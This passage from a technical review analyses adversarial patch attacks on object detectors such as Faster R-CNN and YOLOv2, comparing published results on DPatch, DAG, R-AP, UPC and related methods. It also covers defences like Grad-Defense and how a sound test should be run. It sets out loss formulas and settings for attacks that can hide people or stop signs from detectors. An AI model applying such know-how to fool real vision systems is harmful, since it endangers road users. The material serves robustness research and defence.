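| Update | gradient descent, step size not given | default step size 5 | sign of the gradient, default step size 5 |
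| Iterations | about 200,000 | 500 by default | 500 by default |

The first row changes the attack most. Without a target class, the toolbox's `DPatch` trains the patch as in equation (2) of *DPATCH*, not with the replacement ground truth. For a targeted patch, it takes a target label, as the original does. `RobustDPatch` also has a targeted mode, where a user could restore the replacement ground truth by supplying the patch's own box as the target. The documentation for `DPatch` does not mention clipping, but the user can give the detector object a valid pixel range.

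`RobustDPatch` also differs from Lee and Kolter's attack. They tilted the patch by a few degrees, resized it and moved it around the image, whereas the toolbox crops or rotates the whole image and changes its brightness. The default settings turn off all of these changes, so a patch trained with them is no more robust to such changes than an ordinary one.

The toolbox's default settings can make a test meaningless. The default step size of 5 suits pixel values from 0 to 255. If a detector expects values from 0 to 1, every signed update with a nonzero gradient would set a pixel value to 0 or 1 after clipping. Armory avoids this with a step size of 0.002. The default of 500 iterations is also only 1/400 of the number Liu and colleagues used. When a paper reports that "DPatch" from the toolbox hardly worked, the settings are the first thing to check.

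*DPATCH* does not specify which of Faster R-CNN's loss terms its attack uses, but the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does for its own attacks. According to the toolbox's *object detection* documentation, an attack on a PyTorch Faster R-CNN detector uses all four loss terms by default, and so targets both stages at once. Because the terms can be changed, a researcher could train one patch on the two RPN terms and another on the other two, then compare which objects the detector loses with each patch.

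### What a sound test should report

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the guide to a library built on the toolbox, recommends measuring hallucinated, missing and misclassified objects separately, beside mAP. In the example with four people, these measures would give one false box per image, no missed people and no wrong labels, so readers would not mistake the AP of 50% for a loss of people. A report of these results should state the confidence threshold and preferably use more than one, because counts at a single threshold don't show how far the confidence of real objects has fallen. Armory's definition of a hallucination leaves out repeated boxes on the same object, which Pascal VOC counts as errors, so a test should count those separately.

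Tests should count false boxes on the patch separately and also report a corrected AP like that of Labarbarie and colleagues. False boxes can cause harm, since a car might brake when its detector mistakes a sticker on a wall for a pedestrian. But this failure differs from driving on because the detector missed a real pedestrian, and it would need a different defence. Tests on Faster R-CNN should also raise the limit on output boxes and check whether missing objects return.

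A patch may hide objects by its pattern or just by its size. HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks* warns that a patch can work simply by covering its target. Labarbarie and colleagues avoided this through their choice of photographs, and Armory by putting a green screen in every image. A plain or random patch in the same position would also work as a control. For objects that the patch does not cover, distance from the patch matters. The Armory code includes a tool that plots mAP against generalised IoU with the patch, a version of IoU that also reflects how far apart two boxes are when they do not overlap.

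## How can a patch affect objects it does not touch?

A patch in the corner of a photograph can make a detector miss a dog in the middle without changing any of the dog's pixels. Detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence about it, so the patch may change the dog's own scores through context. The patch can also work through competition, where the dog's scores stay the same but boxes on the patch score higher and fill the limited list of region proposals. The distance between the patch and the dog matters for context but hardly matters for competition.

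### How far a corner patch reaches

Context works only inside the receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width in pixels after $L$ layers as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the step between its neighbouring outputs. For VGG-16 as Faster R-CNN uses it, thirteen convolutions and four pooling layers give 196 pixels. The RPN's 3 × 3 window covers positions 16 pixels apart, so it adds 2 × 16, for a total of 228. This confirms the figure that Ren and colleagues give. They call it the "effective" receptive field, but it is the theoretical one, the region outside which a pixel has no influence at all.

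ResNet-101 is much deeper. The RPN usually reads the output of the fourth of ResNet-101's five groups of layers, where the formula gives a receptive field 835 pixels wide, or 867 with the RPN's own window. Liu and colleagues do not say where they attached their RPN.

Take a 1000 by 600 image with a 40-pixel patch in the top left corner. The patch can change an RPN output only if that output's centre lies within 40 pixels plus half a receptive field of both the left and the top edge:

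| | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive field at the RPN | 228 pixels | 867 pixels |
| Reach from the left and top edges | 154 pixels | 473 pixels |
| Share of RPN positions within reach | 4% | 37% |
| The same for a patch in the centre | 12% | 91% |

The second stage is easier to reach. RoI pooling collects features from the whole proposal, so the patch can affect a class score if it reaches any feature in the box. With VGG-16, the box has to begin within 138 pixels of the left and top edges, and with ResNet-101 within 457. Four objects show the difference:

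| Object and its box (left to right, top to bottom) | VGG-16: objectness | VGG-16: class | ResNet-101: objectness | ResNet-101: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, 60–160, 60–140 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| bus, 100–500, 100–400 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| dog, 350–650, 200–400 | no | no | no | yes |
| car, 700–900, 400–550 | no | no | no | no |

"Objectness" here means the RPN output at the object's centre. A "yes" can mean that the patch reaches only a small part of the object. With VGG-16, for example, it reaches only one of the 49 cells into which RoI pooling divides the bus.

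### Most of the field hardly counts

Pixels near the middle of a receptive field influence the output far more than pixels near its edge, because they reach it by more paths. In one dimension, for example, three layers with filters of width 3 cover seven pixels. The middle pixel has seven paths to the output, and each outermost pixel has only one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the influence approaches a bell curve as layers accumulate. For $n$ layers with equal weights and filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

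$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}.$$

Six layers of width 3 have a theoretical radius of 6 pixels and a standard deviation of 2 pixels. With 24 layers, the radius grows to 24 pixels, but the standard deviation grows only to 4. The effective receptive field, the part with a non-negligible influence, therefore shrinks relative to the theoretical one as a network gets deeper.

Training widens the effective field, but not to the full theoretical size. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 after. If the same ratio held for the RPN on ResNet-101, its effective field would be about 260 pixels wide, and the corner patch would noticeably affect about 5% of the RPN's positions rather than 37%. This is a rough guess because Luo and colleagues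 used a different network and task.

Tests on Faster R-CNN also provide indirect evidence. *Scale-Aware Trident Networks for Object Detection* (2019) describes a test on COCO in which the backbone's filters sampled points farther apart, which widens the receptive field. With ResNet-101, detection of large objects improved, although the theoretical receptive field was already large enough to cover them.

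For an unclipped DPatch, the theoretical field may be the better guide, because extreme pixel values could make even its outer part matter.

### Context attacks on Faster R-CNN

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, tested the context route directly. They changed pixels only in a few background patches, kept them at a distance of at least a fifth of the largest object's longer side, and limited the changes to a level too faint to see. They computed new patches for each of 2,000 COCO images. One version of the attack only lowered the RPN's objectness for correct proposals. These are the mAP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5, next to the theoretical field of each complete backbone according to Araujo and colleagues:

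| Faster R-CNN backbone | Theoretical field (pixels) | mAP before → after (%) | Share of mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 62.4 → 50.7 | 19% |
| MobileNet | 315 | 46.1 → 31.6 | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 64.7 → 47.7 | 26% |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | 66.0 → 39.9 | 40% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 | 70.0 → 38.3 | 45% |

Random noise of the same strength changed no score by more than a point. Except for MobileNet, the loss is larger in networks with larger receptive fields. This is what we would expect if the patch acts through context, but the five networks also differ in depth, so the comparison can't prove that the receptive field is the cause.

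The effect faded with distance. In an example with ResNet-152, a person whom the detector had missed gradually reappeared as the patches moved from 0.2 to 0.6 object lengths away. Even 0.6 lengths is close, so the experiment is weak evidence for an attack from a far corner. In relative terms, accuracy dropped most for small objects. With ResNet-101 and the full attack, mAP fell from 18.3% to 3.7% for the smallest group and from 68.9% to 47.6% for the largest. Li, Bian and colleagues suggest that a receptive field of fixed size covers more of a small object's surroundings. Scaling the patch's distance to the object's size may also contribute, because a fifth of a small object's side is only a few pixels.

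Even ordinary objects can have this effect. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted a cut-out elephant into a photograph of a living room. With the elephant in some positions, Faster R-CNN with a NASNet backbone no longer detected a cup or a book that the elephant did not overlap. They also moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps, but did not name the detector they used for this test. In 4.5% of the positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the detections still changed substantially, meaning that the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5, with missing or extra boxes lowering the average. Detectors can therefore have a small weakness of this kind even before an attacker trains a patch.

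### Blindness from the corner on YOLOv2

The clearest evidence that a fixed patch can hide objects far from it comes from a one-stage detector. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) trained one patch for each Pascal VOC class against YOLOv2. Each patch was 100 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image, covered just under 6% of the area, and sat near the top left corner. Training lowered the probability of the chosen class where objects of that class appeared, but did not target objectness. All pixels were clipped to the valid range.

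For each class, they used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, and they deleted false detections on the patch before computing AP. This ruled out the two simplest alternative explanations for a lower score, that the patch covered an object or was itself detected as one. On images not used in training, mAP fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. The loss varied widely between classes. AP for aeroplanes fell from 79.25% to 29.66%, while AP for dining tables hardly changed. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, plain white patches and random noise did not hurt detection.

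Patch size mattered a great deal. A 75-pixel patch left mAP at 72.25%, and a 50-pixel patch left it at 76.47%, almost the clean score. The 50-pixel patch covers 1.4% of the image, more than a default DPatch covers in a typical Pascal VOC photograph. Saha and colleagues had a different objective from DPatch, but their result makes it doubtful that such a small patch, with valid pixel values, could hide distant objects from YOLOv2 through context.

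In further tests they trained a patch for each image. Some patches lowered objectness instead of class probability and reduced mAP from 76.04% to 58.49%, so context can suppress either score. Others were meant to make the detector relabel objects as a chosen class, but mAP measured against the false labels rose from 0 to only 18.61%, even with 2,000 iterations per image. Relabelling every object in a scene, which Liu and colleagues claimed DPatch could do, is evidently harder than hiding some of them.

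### Restricting context

If the damage comes from distant pixels, a detector that cannot use them should be immune. Saha and colleagues built such a detector by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to 1 × 1, which stops the receptive field from growing there. Its mAP was 59.55% without the patch and 59.57% with it. This is strong evidence that the patch works through context, but the change lowers mAP on clean images by 17 points. Under attack, the restricted detector scores only about 3 points more than the ordinary one.

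Their main defence, Grad-Defense, leaves the filters alone and changes the training. For a detection with box $B$ and class score $y^c$, it measures how strongly the score depends on each position $(i, j)$ of an intermediate feature map $A$:

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right|.$$

Training then rewards the detector when a large share of the total $\beta$ falls inside the box, $\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \beta_{ij} / \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}$. The allowed region therefore scales with the object, whereas small filters impose the same limit on objects of every size.

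| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without patch (%) | mAP with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| 1 × 1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| trained on images with out-of-place objects | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| trained on attacked images (30-step attack) | 70.47 | 50.47 |

Grad-Defense keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy but recovers only about 9 of the 21 points lost. Two simpler defences failed once the attacker took them into account. Blurring the image raised the score under attack to 71.53%, but a patch trained with the blur lowered it to 53.25%. A network that detected 98% of the original patches detected under 6% of those trained to evade it.

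### Does a two-stage detector resist better?

Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) compared Faster R-CNN with the one-stage YOLOv4 in *DPAttack* by drawing thin grids or star shapes over objects in COCO images. They counted an attack as successful if the detector lost every box in the image. A grid with one horizontal and one vertical line succeeded on 75% of images with YOLOv4 and 15.3% with Faster R-CNN. With three lines in each direction, the rates were 100% and 86.5%.

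Wu, Dai and Xia offer two explanations for Faster R-CNN's greater resistance. First, its feature map has one position for every 4 pixels, while YOLOv4's has one for every 32, from which they infer that Faster R-CNN has a smaller receptive field. Second, RoI pooling uses all the features in a proposal, so a local disturbance changes only some of the evidence. The first explanation is weak because the spacing of positions does not determine the width of the receptive field. The original Faster R-CNN has 16-pixel spacing with both VGG-16 and ResNet-101, but its receptive field at the RPN is 228 pixels wide with VGG-16 and 867 with ResNet-101. The second explanation is more convincing, and it applies to the bus above, where the patch reached one of 49 cells. But Wu, Dai and Xia did not test either explanation separately, and they placed their patterns on the objects, so their comparison does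 not measure resistance to a distant patch.

### How false boxes can crowd out real ones

Competition needs no change to the object's scores. Faster R-CNN usually passes 300 proposals to its second stage. If an object's best proposal has rank $r$ and the patch puts $F$ false boxes above it, the proposal survives only if $r + F \leq 300$. Suppose an image contains a bus whose best proposal ranks 1st, a dog at rank 40 and a distant person at rank 150:

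| False boxes ranked above them | Places left | Objects that reach the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | bus, dog, person |
| 100 | 200 | bus, dog, person |
| 200 | 100 | bus, dog |
| 270 | 30 | bus |
| 300 | 0 | none |

The objects' objectness never changes, but in the last row the second stage has nothing to classify except the patch.

Accuracy falls only slightly until false boxes nearly fill the proposal list. In a test by Ren and colleagues with the ZF backbone, the best 100 proposals gave an mAP of 55.1%, compared with 56.8% for 300. A patch whose false boxes took the top 200 of 300 places would therefore lower mAP by only about 2 points by crowding out other proposals.

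A patch also cannot easily produce that many boxes. In the 1000 by 600 image, about 900 anchors can respond to the corner patch with VGG-16 and about 8,100 with ResNet-101, but NMS removes many of them. Two 128-pixel anchors at neighbouring positions, 16 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.78, so NMS deletes one. At 32 pixels apart, the IoU is 0.60 and both stay. False boxes can fill the list only if they differ enough in position, size or shape for NMS to keep them.

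DPatch's training works against competition among proposals for the 300 places. The replacement ground truth contains one small box, so training draws proposals towards the same square, where they overlap and NMS deletes most of them. A patch that fully met its objective would therefore occupy only a few places. Competition should work best for patches whose boxes are badly placed, but the "bike" patch, whose boxes were poor, was much weaker than the "tv" patch, whose box loss converged. This counts against competition as the main cause of DPatch's scores, though two patches are limited evidence.

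A patch cannot directly delete a distant object through NMS, because a box in the corner has an IoU of 0 with a dog in the middle, however high its score. But Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that if a pasted object makes the detector lose object A, A's box no longer suppresses an overlapping box B, so B appears in the output. Such changes could spread further, but only along a chain of overlapping boxes.

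Li, Bian and colleagues come closest to testing competition between proposals on Faster R-CNN. Another version of their attack only raised the objectness of background boxes around the patches, to push them up the ranking. With VGG-16, which has a narrow receptive field, this lowered mAP from 62.4% to 50.7%, as much as hiding real objects did. With ResNet-101, it lowered mAP from 66.0% to 53.9%, but hiding real objects was far more effective. The false boxes may have displaced real proposals or merely survived as false detections, and mAP does not distinguish between the two.

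Detections can also compete at the end, if the program limits how many it returns, as it probably did in the Armory tests on overhead images. The most extreme test produced 100.0 false boxes per image. Armory counts only false boxes with a confidence above 0.5, so even a vehicle detected with moderate confidence could have lost its place. YOLO has only this final list, so competition among proposals explains none of DPatch's results on YOLO.

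### Does position really not matter?

Liu and colleagues concluded from their "bike" patch that position does not matter, because Faster R-CNN searches the whole image. This is consistent with the patch competing with objects for proposals, since it should attract about as many proposals in one place as in another. False detections on the patch also lower AP wherever it is placed.

If a patch affects distant objects by changing their context, its position should matter. A 20-pixel patch pasted into a 500 by 375 Pascal VOC photograph becomes 32 pixels wide when the detector enlarges the photograph to 800 by 600. With ResNet-101, the patch can then affect the output at 45% of the RPN's positions from the corner, and at 77% on average from a random place. With VGG-16, the shares are 4% and 12%. A randomly placed patch should therefore do more damage, but in the DPatch test it did very slightly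 less.

This result is evidence against context as the main cause, at least with ordinary pixel values, though extreme values might hide the difference. With ResNet-101, even a patch in the corner can reach the class scores of any object whose box begins within about 450 pixels of the left and top edges, which includes most large objects in an 800 by 600 image. If extreme pixel values make even a very weak influence decisive, moving the patch would change little.

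Position matters for patches with valid pixels that hide objects through context. The attack by Li, Bian and colleagues had already weakened at a distance of one object length, and Lee and Kolter's printed patch had to be larger to suppress objects farther away. Testing DPatch on Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 could separate this effect from displacement by other boxes, because a patch in one corner cannot change the scores of an object in the opposite corner of that detector's input. If that object still disappears, other boxes must have displaced it.

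## How does attacking proposals differ from attacking classification?

A patch that fools an image classifier may do nothing to a detector. Liu and colleagues support this with a single picture, in which the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues does not fool Faster R-CNN, so we don't know how often such a patch fails.

DPatch attributes the difficulty of attacking detectors to their large number of regions, but the separation between regions probably matters as much. A classifier combines features from the whole image into one label, so in a photo of a dog, a strong pattern anywhere can outweigh the dog. Faster R-CNN classifies each proposal separately, based mainly on the features inside its box. A patch in the corner can therefore change the label of its own region while the dog's region is still labeled "dog". To make the detector miss the dog, an attacker has to remove the dog's proposals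 or change the class scores that the second stage gives them.

### What an attacker faces at each stage

An attack on the RPN has to lower the objectness of nearly every box around an object. In the earlier example of a dog in an 800 by 600 image, 116 anchors had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the dog. If an attack had an independent 99% chance of suppressing each anchor, it would suppress all of them only 31% of the time. But neighbouring anchors depend on nearly the same features and tend to be suppressed together, which helps the attacker. The second stage receives far fewer boxes, usually 300, but several may still cover the same object, and one correctly labelled box is enough for a detection.

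The proposal stage produces an objectness score, which measures whether a region contains an object of any class. Lowering that score can hide a dog or a bus equally well, but it doesn't let the attacker choose a false label. The classification stage scores each class separately, so an attack on it can make the detector label a stop sign "person", or hide the sign by raising the score for "background".

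A two-stage detector misses any object that gets no proposal, because the second stage never examines it. A badly placed proposal does less harm, since the second stage adjusts the box again. An attack on classification can change an object's label while leaving a box around it. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, compared attacks that hide objects with attacks that relabel them. On Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, both kinds brought mAP below 3%. The relabelling attacks left about as many detected boxes as in the clean images, whereas the hiding attack left far fewer. A driving system that only needs to know that something is in the road could still use the mislabelled boxes.

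Gradients are easier to obtain for the RPN's outputs than for class scores. The RPN computes objectness scores and box offsets before NMS and the cut to 300 proposals, so an attacker can backpropagate from them to the pixels without going through either step. An attacker who targets class scores must first choose which proposals to attack, and the set of proposals may change each time the pixels do.

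### Attacks on the class scores

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which adds faint noise to the whole image. For an image $X$ with proposals $t_1, \ldots, t_N$, they minimise

$$L_{\text{DAG}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \right],$$

where $f$ is the raw class score, $l_n$ the correct class and $l'_n$ a wrong one. They shuffle the class names at random for each image, so that every "dog" might become a "boat" and every "person" a "sheep". Each step uses only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues add up the gradients of these proposals, scale the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and apply it to the image. They stop when no correctly classified proposal remains, or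 after 150 steps.

The attack computes its noise using the proposals from the clean image, but the detector generates new proposals for the altered image and may classify those correctly. To prevent this, the attack raises the NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the noise, which increases the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. For example, two 100-pixel-square boxes offset sideways by 10 pixels have an IoU of 0.82, so NMS deletes one of them at the lower threshold but keeps both at the higher one. Most new boxes then lie within a few pixels of a box that the noise already fools, and they are usually misclassified too. In tests on Faster R-CNN with the ZF backbone, mAP fell further as the proposals became denser.

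On the Pascal VOC 2007 test set, DAG lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 69.14% to 5.92% with VGG-16 and from 58.70% to 3.61% with ZF. When Xie and colleagues randomly rearranged the rows and columns of the noise, the mAP with VGG-16 was 68.68%. The damage therefore came from the pattern of the noise rather than its strength. The DPatch experiments lack this kind of control.

ShapeShifter, the printed stop sign of Chen and colleagues, also attacks class scores, but it has to work in many scenes. They solve

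$$\min_{x'} \; E_{x,t}\left[ \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(x, \tanh x'),\, y'\big) \right] + c\, \lVert \tanh x' - x_o \rVert_2^2.$$

$M_t$ applies a random transformation $t$ to the altered sign and places it on a background $x$, and $L_i$ is the class loss of proposal $i$ for the false class $y'$. The last term keeps the altered sign close to the ordinary sign $x_o$, and a smaller $c$ allows stronger changes.

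Chen and colleagues recompute the proposals at every step but hold them fixed when computing each gradient. The attacked proposals therefore update as the sign changes and need not be as dense as in DAG, but the gradient still leaves out how a pixel change moves or removes a proposal. They tested the attack on Faster R-CNN with an Inception-v2 backbone. In indoor photographs of a strongly altered printed sign, the detector reported a "person" in 87% of the tested positions. They counted a success when "person" had the highest confidence of all reported classes, so the detector may also have reported a stop sign.

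### Attacks on the proposal stage

Li and colleagues attack only the RPN. Their method, Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP), also adds noise to the whole image and computes it separately for each image. It is not a patch. They call proposal $j$ positive, and set $z_j = 1$, if its IoU with a real object exceeds 0.1 and its objectness $s_j$ exceeds 0.4. All other proposals have $z_j = 0$. The label loss lowers the objectness of positive proposals:

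$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \log s_j.$$

The shape loss spoils their boxes:

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \sum_{q \in \{x, y, w, h\}} (\delta_{j,q} - \tau_q)^2.$$

The four values $\delta_{j,q}$ are the offsets that the RPN predicts for the centre, width and height of proposal $j$. Each $\tau_q$ is a false target of 100,000. Li and colleagues minimise the sum of the two losses in up to 210 steps and clip the pixels after each step. They stop early if no positive proposal remains or the noise becomes too strong.

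The shape loss should dominate this sum. Its gradient with respect to one offset is about 200,000, because the target is so far away, whereas the gradient of the label loss with respect to a raw objectness score is at most 0.6. Li and colleagues give no weights to balance the two losses. If their program uses the formulas as written, R-AP is mainly an attack on box offsets, although they present it as an attack on both outputs of the RPN. They report no results for either loss alone.

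Offsets far smaller than 100,000 can still do damage. If a box of the right size shifts sideways by a third of its width, its IoU with the object falls to 0.5. With a shift of 82%, it falls to 0.1, and the proposal no longer counts as positive even if its objectness is still high. In the test by Ren and colleagues, switching off the RPN's offsets lowered the detector's mAP by 4.7 points. R-AP should do more harm because it pushes the offsets in a wrong direction.

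The adversarial patch of Wu and colleagues attacks objectness without touching the offsets. They paste it onto every person in an image and minimise

$$L_{\text{obj}} = E_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\, 0\}^2,$$

where $S_i$ is the raw objectness score of candidate box $i$, $I$ is an image and $\theta$ a random change in position, angle or lighting. Boxes with a score below −1 contribute nothing, so training does not waste effort on boxes that the detector would reject anyway.

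These losses affect confident boxes differently. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to a box's raw score. Values are comparable only within a column.

| Objectness of the box | Ordinary RPN loss, box labelled background | R-AP label loss | Wu and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

R-AP's label loss has its smallest gradients on the boxes that the RPN most confidently scores as objects, which are the ones that most need suppressing. The loss of Wu and colleagues has its largest gradients on those boxes, as does the ordinary RPN loss, which DPatch uses if its loss includes the RPN terms.

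Wu and colleagues' patch lowered the AP for "person" from 82.2% to 23.5% on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. A plain grey patch in the same place lowered it to 50.0%, so covering part of the person accounts for more than half of the drop.

### Attacking both stages together

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* combines the two approaches in an attack called UPC, which puts patterns on a person's clothing and accessories. Its RPN loss is

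$$L_{\text{rpn}} = E_{p_i}\left[ \mathcal{L}(s_i, y^t) + s_i \lVert \vec{d}_i - \Delta\vec{d}_i \rVert_1 \right].$$

For each proposal $p_i$, the first term pulls the objectness $s_i$ towards $y^t$, the value for background. The second term pulls the box $\vec{d}_i$ towards a false position and shape, $\Delta\vec{d}_i$. This term multiplies the distance between $\vec{d}_i$ and $\Delta\vec{d}_i$ by $s_i$, so a proposal with low objectness adds little to it, and training can reduce it by lowering $s_i$ as well as by moving the box.

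For the first 100 iterations, training uses this loss and a smoothness term that makes the pattern look more natural. It then adds a class loss and a box loss for the second stage:

$$L_{\text{UPC}} = L_{\text{rpn}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{tv}}.$$

The paper compares the full attack with a version that uses only the class loss. Both versions were tested on Faster R-CNN in computer-generated scenes, with 1,080 images for each setting. The scores are the percentage of images in which the detector still recognised the person with a confidence of at least 0.5:

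| Backbone and pose | No pattern | Class loss only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standing | 98 | 18 | 7 |
| VGG-16, walking | 95 | 6 | 4 |
| VGG-16, sitting | 98 | 54 | 46 |
| ResNet-101, standing | 99 | 30 | 11 |
| ResNet-101, walking | 99 | 16 | 6 |
| ResNet-101, sitting | 99 | 65 | 56 |

The full attack was stronger in every row, but the class loss alone produced most of the effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the RPN loss, because the full attack also adds the second-stage box loss and changes the order of training. A version with the RPN and class losses but no second-stage box loss would have helped separate the effects of the RPN and box losses.

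For a pattern on clothing, simulating how cloth folds and stretches mattered much more than adding the other detector losses. When training left out this simulation, the full attack on VGG-16 left 66% of standing people detected, compared with 7% when training included it.

### Is either stage easier to break?

The attacks differ in too many ways for a comparison of their published scores to answer this:

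| Attack | Scores or losses attacked | Pixels changed | Same pattern in many images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | class scores | whole image | no |
| ShapeShifter | class scores | red part of a stop sign | yes |
| R-AP | RPN objectness and offsets | whole image | no |
| Wu and colleagues | objectness | patch on a person | yes |
| UPC | both stages | parts of clothing and accessories | yes |
| DPatch | detector loss, terms not specified | small square, usually in a corner | yes |

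Chow and colleagues removed some of these differences by running several whole-image attacks on the same Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, using the Pascal VOC test set. "Largest change" is the most that any pixel value changed, as a share of the full range.

| Attack | Main target | mAP (%) | Largest change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 67.37 | – |
| DAG | class scores | 3.56 | 2.4 |
| R-AP | RPN objectness and offsets | 4.78 | 8.2 |
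| object-vanishing | objectness | 0.14 | 3.1 |
| mislabelling, likeliest wrong class | class labels | 2.14 | 3.0 |
| mislabelling, least likely class | class labels | 1.44 | 3.0 |

An attacker allowed to change every pixel can break the detector through either stage. The object-vanishing attack gave the lowest score, but this is weak evidence that objectness is the easier target, because DAG and R-AP changed only about half of the pixels while the other three attacks changed more than 90%. All five scores were also so close to zero that they could differ only slightly.

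None of these results transfers directly to a patch in the corner. DAG and R-AP alter the pixels of the object itself, so the noise fills much of the receptive field of every score they attack. With VGG-16, a default DPatch in the corner can affect only about 4% of the RPN's positions in a 1000 by 600 image. R-AP's success shows that the RPN is vulnerable, but not that a small patch far from the object can attack it successfully.

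### Does a shared proposal stage make attacks transfer?

Li and colleagues chose the RPN because many detectors contain one. They argue that noise which disables a common component should work on detectors whose other details the attacker does not know. To test this, they computed noise on the RPNs of five versions of Faster R-CNN and applied it to all five, and to another two-stage detector called R-FCN. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in percent, on 3,000 COCO images:

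| Source of the noise | VGG-16 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| random noise | 58.7 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| VGG-16 | **5.1** | 34.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | **11.0** | 56.7 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 39.5 | **10.5** | 52.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
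| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | **16.8** | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | **17.3** | 54.4 |
| sum of all five, at half strength | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

Detectors attacked through their own RPN (bold scores) lost 73% to 91% of their mAP. When the noise was made with a different backbone, the Faster R-CNN versions lost only 4% to 26%. For example, the noise that lowered VGG-16's mAP from 59.2% to 5.1% lowered ResNet-101's only from 63.5% to 52.7%. Noise made with a different backbone lowers mAP more than random noise does, but far too little to be a general way of disabling proposal stages.

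These detectors use the same RPN design with different weights. Each RPN is trained on the feature maps of its own backbone, and the noise has to pass through that backbone before it reaches the RPN. Noise that makes an RPN miss an object when the backbone is VGG-16 may therefore have no effect when the backbone is ResNet-101.

For the five Faster R-CNN versions, the summed noise includes noise made for the detector under attack, so its more impressive results there don't show how it affects an unknown detector. Only the R-FCN column measures that effect, a drop of 13.1 points in mAP. On Mask R-CNN, a related model that also outlines each object, the summed noise lowered mAP from 60.3% to 43.6%. The attacker needed full access to five other detectors for this.

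In a comparison by Xie and colleagues, attacks on class scores also transferred much better between networks that shared a backbone than between networks that shared a detector design. Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone scored 68.88% on 687 clean images. Noise generated on Faster R-CNN with a ZF backbone lowered this to 66.63%. Noise generated on a segmentation network, which labels pixels and has no proposal stage but also used VGG-16, lowered it to 56.33%.

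Chow and colleagues found that R-AP noise from Faster R-CNN hardly affected the one-stage detector SSD, although both used VGG-16. The mAP of SSD fell from 76.11% to 75.77% with 300-pixel inputs, and from 79.83% to 76.84% with 512-pixel inputs. But this test can't show whether a shared backbone matters, because they had made the noise for images of 600 by 600 pixels and had to shrink it for SSD. Resizing alone can remove most of the effect. When they changed only the input size of the original Faster R-CNN, its mAP under R-AP rose from 4.78% at 600 pixels to 56.96% at 500 and 53.21% at 700.

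The patterns from *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* allow a different check because they were trained to work at different sizes. Those in the table below were made using Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. Without the patterns, every detector listed recognised 99% or 100% of the walking people.

| Two-stage detector | People still recognised (%) | One-stage detector | People still recognised (%) |
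|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 25 | YOLOv2 | 38 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 43 | RetinaNet | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 78 | YOLOv3 | 71 |

If the attack transferred between detectors because they share a proposal stage, the two-stage detectors should do clearly worse. The averages are 49% and 53%, a small gap compared with the differences within each group. Three detectors of each kind are too few to rule out a modest advantage, but the results offer little support for the claim.

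### Is DPatch an attack on the proposal stage?

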